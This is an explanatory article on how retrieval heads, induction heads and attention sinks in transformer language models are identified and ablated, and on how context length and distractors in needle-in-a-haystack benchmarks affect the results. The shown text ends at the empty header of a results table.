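# Context length and distractor load as tests of retrieval heads, induction heads and attention sinks

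## What are retrieval heads, induction heads and attention sinks, and why test them under load?

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each token from the ones before it. Attention heads, small units that work in parallel inside each layer, pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. A large model has hundreds or thousands of these heads, and some have recognisable functions. An induction head continues a pattern that occurred earlier in the text, and a retrieval head carries a stated fact from anywhere in the text into the answer. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a lot of attention although its content is little use.

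Researchers learn what a head does mostly by disabling it and seeing what the model can no longer do. The result may depend on how hard the test is, since a fact is harder to find forty pages back, among a dozen similar ones, than two sentences back. This matters in practice because models keep the keys and values of earlier tokens in memory, which takes up a lot of space in long texts. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) suggests that engineers might discard most of these keys and values for every head that does not retrieve. If they choose those heads using only short, easy tests, the model could perform worse than expected on long documents.

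### How an attention head works

Every token has a vector, a long list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. An attention head uses it to compute three shorter vectors, called the query, key and value. The head matches the current token's query against the key of each token it can read, including the current one. Each of these tokens also has a value, which holds the content that the head can pass on.

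The head compares the query with each key by taking their dot product. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, divide the result by the square root of the number of components in the vectors, because dot products grow with that number and would otherwise push the next step to extremes. The outcome is the attention logit, a raw score *s* for each token. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

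$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The weights are all positive and sum to one. The head multiplies each value vector by its weight, adds up the products, passes the total through an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream of the current token. The calculation must exclude later tokens because the model is supposed to predict them. Vaswani and colleagues therefore set the logits of later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

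Elhage and colleagues split an attention head into two parts. The query-key circuit determines where the head reads, and the output-value circuit determines what it writes as a result. One can study what the heads write separately by recording all the attention weights in one run of the model and holding them fixed in a second. A map of attention weights is incomplete evidence in a test because it shows only where a head reads, and a head can put nearly all its weight on a token while writing almost nothing.

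### Three objects, with an example of each

When a text runs A B … A, an induction head makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if a letter mentions Ilse Varga and "Ilse" appears again two paragraphs later, the head makes "Varga" more likely to follow. The induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, which copies some information about each token into the position of the next one. The position of "Varga" therefore contains information about "Ilse". The induction head matches the second "Ilse" to that information, attends to "Varga", and copies it.

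*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output raises the model's score for that token as the next one (copying). Because the tokens are random, a head can't meet these criteria by relying on familiar word pairs.

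For a retrieval head, take a long manual in which page 3 says "The passphrase for the vault is copper lantern". On page 40 somebody asks for the passphrase. As the model writes "copper", the retrieval head attends to "copper" on page 3, and as the model writes "lantern", to "lantern". Wu and colleagues turn this into a number. They plant a sentence (the needle) in unrelated text (the haystack) and ask about it. A head gets a hit whenever the token that the model is generating is a needle token and is also the token, inside the needle, to which the head gives its largest weight. The retrieval score is the share of needle tokens that the head hits:

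$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens that the head hits}}{\text{all needle tokens}}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues average the score over several hundred trials and count any head above 0.1 as a retrieval head, which is a fairly generous convention.

They distinguish retrieval heads from induction heads because a retrieval head redirects information that the context calls for and does not infer a repeating pattern. But the two definitions overlap. Once the model has written "copper", the text contains a repeated token, so a plain induction head would attend to "lantern" on page 3 and score a hit. Only the first word of the answer requires a link between the question and the needle, and even that link is unnecessary if the model opens its reply with "The passphrase for the vault is". So an experimenter can't tell from a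 high retrieval score alone which of the two mechanisms is at work.

Attention sinks arise because the softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so the head must attend to something even when it has nothing to retrieve. When the model is writing ordinary prose on page 20 of the manual and has no fact to fetch, the retrieval head's attention tends to go to the first token. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), who coined the term in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, explain that every later token can attend to the first one, so training can most easily turn it into a sink.

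*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that responds sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the special token that marks the beginning of the text. That token's value vector is very small, so the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream while attending to it. Barbero and colleagues compare the head to an "if-else" statement and call its default behavior an approximate no-op. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads in the same way, as attending to the first token and doing nothing when there is no earlier match. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) summarizes this line of work by describing the sink as a gate that switches individual heads off.

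An experimenter can test a retrieval head or an induction head by deleting it. An attention sink is a token, so testing it means removing the token or stopping heads from attending to it. Every head that attended to the sink must then shift that attention weight to other tokens.

### Ways to disable a head

Ablation means disabling a component to see what fails. The simplest form sets an attention head's output to zero. Olsson and colleagues liken it to a gene knockout, in which biologists remove a gene to learn its function. They distinguish two versions. In a full ablation, losing the head can affect everything downstream, including where later heads attend. In a pattern-preserving ablation, the experimenter first records all the attention weights and then reuses them in the ablated model, so later heads attend to the same positions and only the content they read there changes.

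*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) describes an easy mistake in ordinary ablation code. The output matrix mixes the contributions of all the heads in a layer, so zeroing one head's slice after that step removes a small part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the intended head's in place. To remove only the intended head, the experimenter has to zero its slice before the output matrix is applied.

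Even a correct zero is a somewhat drastic intervention, since the later layers may never have received a zero there in training. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) reports an argument by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that if a head adds the value 100 to the residual stream whatever the input is, zeroing it could wreck the model. Mean ablation avoids this problem by substituting the head's average output over a reference set of texts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as its average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zeroing removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the deviation. The paper nonetheless uses zeroing as a deliberately aggressive test, and treats a large effect only as evidence that the model needs those heads when the alternative is complete removal.

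Mean ablation is harder to use in tests under load because a head's average output over short texts may differ from its average over very long ones. An experimenter who computes the average at one length and inserts it at another may introduce the kind of unusual activation that mean ablation is meant to avoid.

Zeroing a head tests whether the model needs it at all, but an experimenter can also block the head's attention to chosen tokens to test whether it needs that text. This more selective method sets the head's logits for those tokens to minus infinity, as Vaswani and colleagues do to hide later tokens. It can hide just the needle from one head, or everything before the last thousand tokens. The head keeps working, and its attention weight spreads over the tokens that are still visible.

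Whichever method one picks, a drop in performance proves little on its own, because removing fifty heads may make a model worse at everything. Experimenters therefore run a random-head control, in which they ablate the same number of other heads and check that the damage is smaller. Wu and colleagues use random non-retrieval heads for this. Huang argues for a stricter control. He draws a thousand random sets of heads to get a distribution for comparison, then another thousand that match the chosen heads layer by layer, since a head in an early layer feeds everything above it and may look important for that reason alone. He also measures the damage on examples he did not use to choose the heads.

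### The reasoning behind tests under load

This line of research rests on the argument that if a head's function is to find distant or contested information, removing it should reduce performance only a little on easy inputs and a lot on hard ones. On an easy input, the head may attend to the sink, where it contributes almost nothing, or the model may have other routes to the same answer. Olsson and colleagues note that a mechanism that uses two heads can sometimes work reasonably well with one. Hard inputs should leave fewer such alternatives.

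Load, here, is anything that makes retrieval harder, and it comes in three forms which often travel together.

**Context length** is the amount of text that the head has to choose from. It should matter because the softmax divides a fixed total of attention among all the tokens. Suppose the target's attention logit is 8 points above that of every other token. The target gets about 75 percent of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 3 percent among 100,000. Real logits are not so uniform, but the problem is general. Barbero and colleagues cite a proof by Veličković and colleagues (2024) that attention over the whole text cannot stay sharp once the context grows long enough, because the spread of the logits is limited.

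**Distance** is how far the target is from the question. Attention logits depend on position as well as content. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which encodes position by rotating parts of the query and key vectors at different frequencies, so the same sentence can get different logits when it is farther away. An experimenter can raise length alone by adding text before the target, or distance alone by moving the target earlier in a text of fixed length. Adding text between the target and the question raises both.

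**Distractors** are passages that resemble the target or bear on the question without giving the right answer, such as "The passphrase for the boathouse is silver harbour." If the manual also says that the passphrase *for the vault* is silver harbour, that statement conflicts with the target, and the model needs another rule to choose between them, such as trusting the later statement. Distractors can interfere with retrieval even in a short text. In the example with 1,000 other tokens, adding one rival token with the same logit as the target cuts the target's weight from 75 percent to about 43 percent. To vary distractor load alone, experimenters can replace neutral filler with distractors of the same length.

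The prediction concerns a difference between two differences, which statisticians call an interaction:

$$\text{interaction} = (\text{intact} - \text{ablated})_{\text{high load}} - (\text{intact} - \text{ablated})_{\text{low load}}$$

In an invented example, a model given a short text answers 98 percent of questions correctly with its retrieval heads intact and 95 percent with them removed. With a long text, it answers 90 percent and 50 percent. Removing the heads therefore lowers accuracy by 40 points under high load and 3 under low load, so the interaction is 37 points. It would be zero if removing them lowered accuracy equally under both loads. Huang uses the same arithmetic for a different purpose, subtracting a head's effect on an unrelated control task from its effect on the task of interest.

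The random-head control has to go through the same formula, because a long text may strain the model so much that removing any heads lowers the score. If removing random heads lowers the score by 1 point on the short text and 12 on the long one, 11 of the 37 points reflect general fragility, and only the remaining 26 are specific to the retrieval heads. Making this correction requires running the control at both loads.

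A positive interaction isn't conclusive either, because it depends on the scale of measurement. Accuracy counts an answer as right whether the model was barely or overwhelmingly confident in it. Removing a head may do the same harm at both loads, but on the short text the model may have enough margin to keep answering correctly (a ceiling effect). Conversely, a model that answers only 20 percent of the hard questions correctly while intact can lose at most 20 points on them, however much its heads contribute. Huang therefore measures the log-probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which still changes when accuracy is at its ceiling or floor.

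## How is a needle-in-a-haystack test built, and what makes it hard?

Most experiments on retrieval heads use a needle-in-a-haystack test, repeated at many context lengths and needle positions. Each design choice changes what an attention head has to do. These choices include the three forms of load, whether the question shares words with the needle, and how long the answer is.

### Building a test step by step

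The sentence from the vault manual, "The passphrase for the vault is copper lantern," makes a good needle because it is invented, so the model can't have learned it in training. Real facts are riskier because if a model can answer from memory, ablating its retrieval heads may appear harmless. In *RULER*, Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave Yi-34B, an open-weight model, questions from an existing reading-comprehension dataset. When the input was very long, some of its answers matched the ones it gave with no passages.

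The next choice is the haystack, and *The First Drop of Ink* (Gao, Chen and Huang, 2026) uses three kinds. The easy kind repeats a few sentences about green grass and blue sky, and the random kind consists of arbitrary Wikipedia passages. Both are neutral filler, which mainly increases the number of keys competing for the head's attention. The hard kind consists of passages that a keyword search returns for the question but that don't contain the answer. These are distractors, so their keys are probably also more similar to the target's. Gao and colleagues used a language model to screen the hard passages, since any that contained the answer would make the test easier.

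Depth is a proportion of the haystack's length, so lengthening the haystack at a fixed depth also puts more text between the needle and the question at the end. In a haystack of 8,000 tokens of essays, a needle at a depth of 25 percent has about 2,000 tokens before it and about 6,000 between it and the question. At the same depth in a haystack of 32,000 tokens, about 24,000 tokens separate the needle from the question. To keep the distance at 6,000 tokens, the experimenter would have to move the needle to a depth of about 81 percent.

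The unit of length also matters because models split text into tokens differently. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) therefore measures its haystacks in characters, from 10,000 to one million. Hsieh and colleagues observed abrupt drops in performance when the text was longer than any the model saw in training. These drops may have more to do with unfamiliar positions than with the difficulty of finding the needle, so an ablation test is easier to interpret if it stays within the trained length.

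The question usually comes last. A question such as "What is the passphrase for the vault?" shares the words "passphrase" and "vault" with the needle, so a head can find the needle by matching words. If the question were "What should I say to open the strongroom?", the head would need a representation of meaning computed by earlier layers.

The simplest way to score the reply is to check whether it contains "copper lantern". This works for invented phrases and numbers but less well for ordinary answers. On HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, Gao and colleagues found that string matching rejected 36 correct answers out of 200, for instance because the model wrote "3" instead of "three". They instead used a language model as the judge, which wrongly rejected 17 of the 400 answers they checked by hand.

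Finally, the experimenter runs the test at every combination of length and depth and displays the scores as a grid. Eight lengths and eleven depths make 88 combinations for a single needle, before any repetition or ablation.

### Passkeys and essays

*Landmark Attention* (Mohtashami and Jaggi, 2023) used an early version of the test, called passkey retrieval. Mohtashami and Jaggi hid a random number between 1 and 50,000 among repeated sentences about grass and sky, and asked the model for it at the end. They ran 50 trials at each length, placed the number at random positions and scored the first integer in the model's reply. LLaMA 7B, which Meta trained on texts of 2,048 tokens, found the number in inputs up to slightly longer than that, but failed completely on much longer ones. They then fine-tuned the model to fetch blocks of earlier text using special marker tokens, and this version could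 still find the number at 32,000 tokens.

Passkey retrieval is an easy test of an attention head. The filler repeats a few sentences that don't resemble the needle, and the answer has at most five digits. The prompt ends with "The pass key is", the same words that come before the number in the needle, so an induction head could find the number.

Later in 2023 the developer Greg Kamradt published the test that gave the method its name. He hid a sentence about San Francisco, the needle, in a haystack of essays by the investor Paul Graham. According to the *NIAH* page of the evaluation toolkit LOOM-Scope, his procedure is to place a random fact in a long context, ask the model to retrieve it, and vary the fact's depth and the context's length. The head has a much more varied set of keys to reject than in the passkey test, although few of them have much to do with the needle. In *RULER*, Hsieh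 and colleagues describe the accuracy of 17 models on this plain test as nearly perfect.

Kamradt varied the depth because a model may use some positions better than others. Nelson Liu and colleagues (2024) found that models favour information at the start and end of a context and neglect the middle, an effect they called "lost in the middle". In *Context Rot*, however, Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found no notable variation across eleven needle positions. They did find a positional effect when models had to reproduce a long run of one repeated word with a single odd word in it. Models put the odd word in the right place most often when it came near the beginning. An ablation study that tests needles at a single depth could therefore give a misleading result, since the damage there may not be typical of other depths.

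### Several needles in one haystack

Hsieh and colleagues built RULER because models already scored almost perfectly on the plain test. Their needles are sentences such as "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", where "long-context" is the key and the number is the value. This key is a name in the text, not the key vector in an attention head. They vary how many needles the haystack contains and how many the model must return.

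| Version | Needles in the haystack | What the model must return | Demand on the heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single needle | long-context: 12345 | The number for long-context | Find one item in neutral filler |
| Multi-key | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | The number for long-context | Tell the target from an item with almost the same wording |
| Multi-value | long-context: 12345; long-context: 54321 | Both numbers for long-context | Attend to several equally good matches, one after another |
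| Multi-query | long-context: 12345; large-model: 54321 | The numbers for both names | Find several different items and copy more tokens |

Yi-34B, which accepts up to 200,000 tokens, was almost perfect on the plain version, but adding distracting needles steadily lowered its accuracy. In the extreme multi-key version, where every sentence of the haystack is another needle, Yi lost about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, somewhat beyond its stated limit. It often returned a number from near the correct needle, which Hsieh and colleagues interpret as finding roughly the right area but not the exact key.

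Increasing the number of questions from one to eight lowered Yi's score by about 15 points. When one name had several values, Yi often repeated a value and left out others. These errors can be hard to trace to a single head because the model has to find each value and keep track of which ones it has already given.

The length of the answer also affects how hard the test is. Hsieh and colleagues sometimes used a 32-digit identifier instead of a seven-digit number, and the model Yi sometimes failed to return all of it in contexts above 128,000 tokens. Suppose that a model copies each digit correctly 99 percent of the time and that its errors are independent. It would get all of a seven-digit number right about 93 percent of the time, but all of a 32-digit identifier only about 72 percent of the time. A test with long answers can therefore reveal damage to a head that is too slight to show up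 in short ones.

The full RULER benchmark has 13 tasks, including following chains of variables and counting words, so its average only partly measures retrieval. The averages still show why length matters. With 4,000 tokens, three models were nearly tied, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 96.7 percent, OpenAI's GPT-4 at 96.6 percent and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 96.5 percent. With 128,000 tokens, they scored 94.4, 81.2 and 66.6 percent. Developers claimed that all 17 models tested could handle at least 32,000 tokens, but only about half met the benchmark's standard for satisfactory performance at that length. RULER doesn't break down its scores at each length by depth, so they can't show whether these losses were concentrated in the middle of the text.

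### Removing the shared words

In all of these tests, the question repeats words from the needle. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) designed NoLiMa, short for "No Literal Matching", to remove this overlap. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives the example of the needle "Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House" and the question "Which character has been to Dresden?" The needle doesn't contain the word "Dresden", so the model has to connect the opera house with the city. The answer is a single name, so the hard part is finding the right sentence, not copying a long string.

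This changes which heads may be useful. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) point out in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* that a head can attend to a landmark while writing the person's name into the residual stream. The token it attends to most is then not the one the model is about to generate, so the retrieval score would miss that head even if the answer depended on it.

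Small open models score poorly on NoLiMa even in fairly short texts. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B falls from 36.7 percent at 4,000 tokens to 17.2 percent at 32,000, and that of Qwen3-4B from 30.6 to 4.0 percent. On a question-answering task called QA-1, the same two models fall only from 86.4 to 77.0 percent and from 85.2 to 75.4 percent over the same range. At 32,000 tokens, an ablation could lower Qwen3-4B's NoLiMa accuracy by at most 4 points, which is too little to show much damage.

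A model may also fail a NoLiMa question because it lacks outside knowledge. Hong and colleagues report that 72.4 percent of the needle-question pairs require such knowledge, for example the location of a museum. A model that doesn't know where the Semper Opera House is could find the needle and still answer wrongly. But missing knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation* describes a method that adjusts the position encoding according to the question, and this raises Qwen2.5-7B's score from 36.7 to 56.5 percent at 4,000 tokens. Changing how the model handles positions presumably doesn't add outside knowledge, so much of its original difficulty was probably in finding or using the needle.

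The tests in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* add a second needle, which agrees with world knowledge in one version and contradicts it in another. The model must also cite the needles that support its answer. This gives some evidence of whether the model used the text or relied on what it already knew.

### Planted distractors

In July 2025 Chroma, a company that makes search databases for AI applications, published *Context Rot*. Hong and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3, at eight lengths and eleven needle positions. Chroma has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts are unreliable, since search databases are an alternative to them, but the team released its code so that others could repeat the tests.

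"Context Rot" used eight needles for each question, varying their similarity to it by degree instead of dividing them into word matches and meaning matches. Similarity was measured with embeddings, vectors that represent the meaning of a text. For the questions about Paul Graham's essays, it ranged from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction. The less similar the needle was to the question, the faster accuracy fell as the text grew. In short texts the stronger models did well even with the least similar needles, so they could evidently connect needle and question when there was little else to read.

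For the distractor tests, Hong and colleagues chose a needle that was easy to match. The question asked for the best writing advice that the narrator got from a college classmate, and the needle gave the answer as writing every week. They wrote four distractors, each of which fails the question on a particular detail:

- The advice came from a college professor.
- It was the *worst* advice from the classmate.
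- The classmate was from high school.
- The narrator used to consider it the best advice, but no longer does.

A head that matched only "best writing advice" and "classmate" could easily attend to one of these sentences. The last one is especially hard to reject because the words that rule it out come at the end. Even one distractor lowered accuracy, and all four lowered it further. Some distractors lowered it much more than others, and these differences grew as the text got longer.

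When distractors were present, GPT models had the highest rate of confident wrong answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 tended to abstain, stating that they could not find an answer. Accuracy counts both as failures, but the difference helps in interpreting head ablations. An answer taken from a distractor suggests that the model retrieved the wrong passage. An abstention may mean that no passage matched the question well enough or that the model detected the ambiguity.

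The needle in Kamradt's design has nothing to do with the surrounding text, a problem that *RULER* and similar tests inherit and that *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues makes the needle easier to retrieve. Hong and colleagues also tested this common criticism, with mixed results. In a haystack of Paul Graham essays, models did better with needles about an unrelated topic, as the criticism predicts, but in a haystack of research papers, the needle's topic made little difference. Shuffling the sentences of the haystack had a more consistent effect. All 18 models did better on shuffled text than on coherent essays, although a stray sentence ought to stand out more in an orderly argument. Even neutral filler can therefore affect the result, so an experimenter who compares two lengths should use the same kind of filler for both.

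### Items that differ only in their order

Multi-round co-reference resolution (MRCR) goes further by using identical requests. The model receives a long conversation in which a user asks several times for the same thing, such as a riddle about cars, and gets a different riddle each time. At the end, the user asks the model to repeat the sixth one. Neither the words nor the meaning of the request distinguishes the sixth riddle from the others, so the model needs some record of their order. It then has to copy the whole riddle, which is much longer than a passkey.

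Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, compared models on OpenAI's public version of MRCR and four other tasks, using 100 examples per task, each at most 128,000 words long. Palmyra X5, from the company Writer, had the highest MRCR score, 0.256. GPT-4.1 scored 0.214 on MRCR but answered 88 percent of the single-step questions correctly in a RULER task with many distracting passages.

The two scales are different. MRCR's score measures how closely the reply matches the correct text, and is zero if the reply doesn't start with the random code the model was told to put there. A score of 0.256 doesn't mean that the model gave the right text a quarter of the time. The results are from September 2025 and cover models such as GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released that April. They are useful for comparing the difficulty of the tests, but they don't show what the strongest models of 2026 can do. Developers'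 own figures can also be hard to compare. Mai and Attia note that Google evaluated Gemini 2.0 on an internal version of MRCR that outside researchers could not obtain.

### Why the plain test is still in use

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that context windows have grown from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, one million and even ten million. A test on which most models score close to 100 percent over much of that range can't rank them. It can still help researchers locate retrieval heads, which requires examples where retrieval succeeded. When a model answers correctly, researchers know which tokens it had to find and can check which heads attended to them as it wrote each word. The relevant heads may not have worked at all if the answer is wrong.

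Gema and colleagues, for instance, discard any trial in which the reply contains half or less of the words in the correct answer. This rule would remove few of a good model's trials on the plain test, but it might remove most of them on a harder test, and the remaining trials could be unusually easy. The plain test also suits the retrieval score because the correct answer repeats the needle's words.

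The plain test mainly identifies heads that copy. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* that this may overlook heads that retrieve by meaning. They instead measure how much attention heads direct from the words of the question to the relevant passages, using realistic questions about long conversations and books. Their method avoids the problem of discarded trials because the model doesn't have to generate an answer, but somebody must label the relevant passages.

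Ablation also requires access to a model's weights, because the experimenter has to disable its heads. Of the models that Mai and Attia compared, only the two versions of Meta's Llama 4 had open weights. Gema and colleagues worked with six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, and Zhang and colleagues with models of 3 to 70 billion. Gema and colleagues also used NoLiMa texts of only 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, a small fraction of the lengths in the leading comparisons.

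Model size can affect how much load reduces performance. Hsieh and colleagues compared three Yi models, with 6, 9 and 34 billion parameters, trained on the same data mix and context length. The largest was much better than the smallest at 4,000 tokens and lost less performance as the text grew. If removing a head disables a small model at 32,000 tokens, removing a similar head from a larger model may therefore do less damage. The larger model could still perform well enough at that length to tolerate the loss, or have other heads that do the same work.

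## What happens when retrieval heads are removed?

Removing the heads that copy a needle from the context makes a model much worse at retrieving it, while removing the same number of other heads usually does little harm. Wu and colleagues showed this in 2024, in the study that introduced retrieval heads, and others have since replicated the result on newer models. It is less clear whether the remaining heads can compensate, and how much of the drop in performance on other tasks is due to failed retrieval.

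### Finding the heads

Wu and colleagues prepared three needles, each with its own question and haystack. They tested each needle at 20 context lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens and at 10 depths, for 600 trials per model. In each trial they computed every head's retrieval score, the share of the needle's tokens that the head copied. They classified heads with an average score above 0.1 as retrieval heads.

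With a needle of ten tokens, a head can get an average score of 0.1 by copying one token in every trial or the whole needle in one trial out of ten. Wu and colleagues therefore also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. Twelve heads did so in every trial in Llama-2-7B-80K, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with extra training on long texts, and 36 did in Yi-6B-200K. Weaker heads responded only to certain content, such as the words "in Dolores Park" in a needle about San Francisco.

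Across the models, 3 to 6 percent of heads scored above 0.1, fewer than 1 percent scored above 0.5, and between 45 and 73 percent never copied a needle token. Scores also vary widely among the retrieval heads. Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024) reproduces the notes to the study's code, which list the ten strongest heads in Llama-2-7B-80K. The first three score 0.94, 0.92 and 0.80, and the tenth scores 0.40.

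Further training hardly changed which heads were retrieval heads. Retrieval scores in Llama-2-7B and its long-context version had a correlation of 0.84, so the heads were largely in place before the model learned to handle long texts.

### The needle test without them

Wu and colleagues wrote new needles for the ablation experiments, so they could test the retrieval heads on sentences that hadn't been used to select them. They removed the heads in order of retrieval score, highest first, and compared the result with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

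Llama-2-7B-80K averaged 63.6 out of 100 on needle tests of up to 100,000 tokens with its top 20 retrieval heads removed, and 94.7 with 20 random heads removed. Removing 50 retrieval heads, about 5 percent of the total, lowered scores below 50 for Llama-2-7B-80K, Yi-6B-200K and Mixtral-8x7B, which uses only some of its feed-forward parameters for each token. Retrieval heads also mattered more than random heads in Jamba, which combines attention with a state-space model, another way of carrying information forward.

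In a model with about a thousand heads, roughly 50 score above the 0.1 threshold, so removing 50 removes about the whole set. Removing 20 already did a lot of damage, as one would expect if a few heads do most of the copying.

### How the answers go wrong

Wu and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into three types. Their example uses the needle about San Francisco, a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park on a sunny day.

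- **Incomplete retrieval:** the model gives part of the needle. It recommends Dolores Park on a sunny day, for example, but leaves out the sandwich.
- **Hallucination:** the model makes up an answer, such as visiting the Golden Gate Bridge.
- **Wrong extraction:** the model gives irrelevant content from elsewhere in the haystack.

Removing retrieval heads first made answers incomplete. This typically began once the heads scoring above 0.4 were gone, only about ten heads in Llama-2-7B-80K. As more heads were removed, hallucinations became more common, until retrieval failed completely.

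Wrong extraction also occurred in intact models, when the retrieval heads were active but attended to the wrong passage. Unlike the other two errors, it can therefore occur even when the heads copy accurately. When an intact model hallucinated, its retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, the usual attention sink.

The incomplete answers suggest that retrieval is divided among the heads. In the first version of their paper, Wu and colleagues wrote that the heads "compensate each other's functionality", because a model can still retrieve part of the needle after some of them are removed. But this could happen without any head changing what it does. If one head normally copies "sandwich" and another copies "Dolores Park", removing the first still leaves "Dolores Park" in the answer, without any other head replacing the first. Compensation in the stronger sense requires another head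 to start copying "sandwich" once the first is removed.

### Do other heads take over?

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for this stronger kind of compensation. They scored the heads separately for each token of the answer instead of averaging over many trials. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each step, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads did so at some point. On average, only about 28 percent of the heads active in either of two consecutive steps were active in both.

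Their needle was a random identifier, as in "The magic word is [identifier]". At each step they ran the model normally, noted which heads were copying, and discarded the output token. They then reran the step with those heads disabled. This did far more damage than disabling an equal number of heads from a fixed list of the strongest ones, which shows that a fixed list misses heads that matter at particular steps.

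To measure compensation, Lin and colleagues disabled a growing number of the active heads, using a haystack of 5,000 tokens, and counted the heads that started copying only after the others were disabled. When they disabled five or more, an average of between 4.5 and 7 of the model's 20 strongest retrieval heads started copying in this way, counted at the step of each answer where this number was highest. Accuracy still fell from 100 percent to zero by the time 20 heads were disabled.

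So the model has some backup, but too little to produce the right answer in this test. Two features of the design may exaggerate the damage. A single wrong character in the identifier made the whole answer count as a failure, so partial compensation could easily go unnoticed. The experimenters also chose new heads at every step, so they could disable many more than 20 different heads over one answer, whereas a fixed ablation leaves the model's other heads available throughout.

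Redundancy also makes it hard to judge heads one at a time. If either of two heads can copy a word on its own, the model fails only when both are removed, so single ablations would suggest that neither matters. *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) reports a similar problem in experiments that disabled only part of each head. Qwen2.5-14B lost almost no accuracy when 30 percent of its retrieval heads were partly disabled, but nearly all of it when every one was.

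### Which other tasks suffer

The needle test is artificial, so Wu and colleagues also tested Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 on question answering. GPT-4 wrote the questions from paragraphs in recent news articles, which the model was unlikely to have seen in training. They scored the answers with F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The model scored between 55 and 57 when it was intact or had random heads removed. Its score fell to 47.5 with 50 retrieval heads removed and to 32.3 with 100 removed.

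Tasks that draw on knowledge from training should depend less on retrieval heads. Wu and colleagues tested this with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and had the model give only its answer. The intact model scored 57.0 percent. Removing 50 retrieval heads did not change the score, and removing 100 lowered it to about 54 percent, as did removing 100 random heads.

The outcome was different when the model wrote out its reasoning first (chain of thought). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 45.1 percent to about 22 percent with 50 retrieval heads removed, and to 2 percent with 100 removed. In one problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. With 100 retrieval heads removed, the model gave a weekly total of 360 metres instead of 540 because it replaced the numbers in the question with others. Wu and colleagues argue that accuracy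 fell because the model needs to look back at the question and at its earlier steps while reasoning.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison supports it less well than it seems to:

- Without chain of thought, the intact model solved only about 2.5 percent of the GSM8K problems. It had almost nothing to lose, so the small effect of ablation there doesn't show that direct answers need no retrieval.
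- Random heads mattered too. The results appear to show GSM8K accuracy with chain of thought falling to about 34 percent without 50 random heads and 21 percent without 100. Roughly half of the 23-point loss from removing 50 retrieval heads could therefore be general damage.
- On MMLU with chain of thought, removing 100 retrieval heads left about 25 percent, which is what guessing among four options would give. Removing 100 random heads left only about 29 percent.
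- On MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, the model scored below 20 in every condition, so the differences say little.

The direct answers on MMLU are thus the best evidence that stored knowledge survives the loss of retrieval heads. However, *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) reports that thinning out or removing attention lowered scores on MMLU much more than on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. It concludes that harder tasks need retrieval, while general language ability needs it less. A model answering an exam question from memory must still process the question and its options, so removing enough attention could make it fail even if its stored knowledge is intact. Wu and colleagues removed up to 100 heads, which may have left enough attention to process the question and options.

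Wu and colleagues' suggestion that removing retrieval heads affects only facts, not fluency, is also doubtful. In the needle test, the model with retrieval heads removed wrote fluent sentences with the wrong content, such as advice to go to the beach. But when asked to paraphrase a sentence about a forest, a model with 100 retrieval heads removed wrote that "murmurous shapes say colossal tales". With 100 random heads removed instead, it paraphrased the same sentence quite well.

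### Repeating the test on newer models

In June 2026 Bayram, an independent researcher, published an experiment in which he set the outputs of chosen heads to zero. He hid needles in text from old books. Each needle had the form "The secret passphrase is CODE.", with a random five-character code. He tested 50 samples at each of three context lengths, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Intact accuracy | Without retrieval heads | Without as many random heads |
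|---|---|---|---|---|
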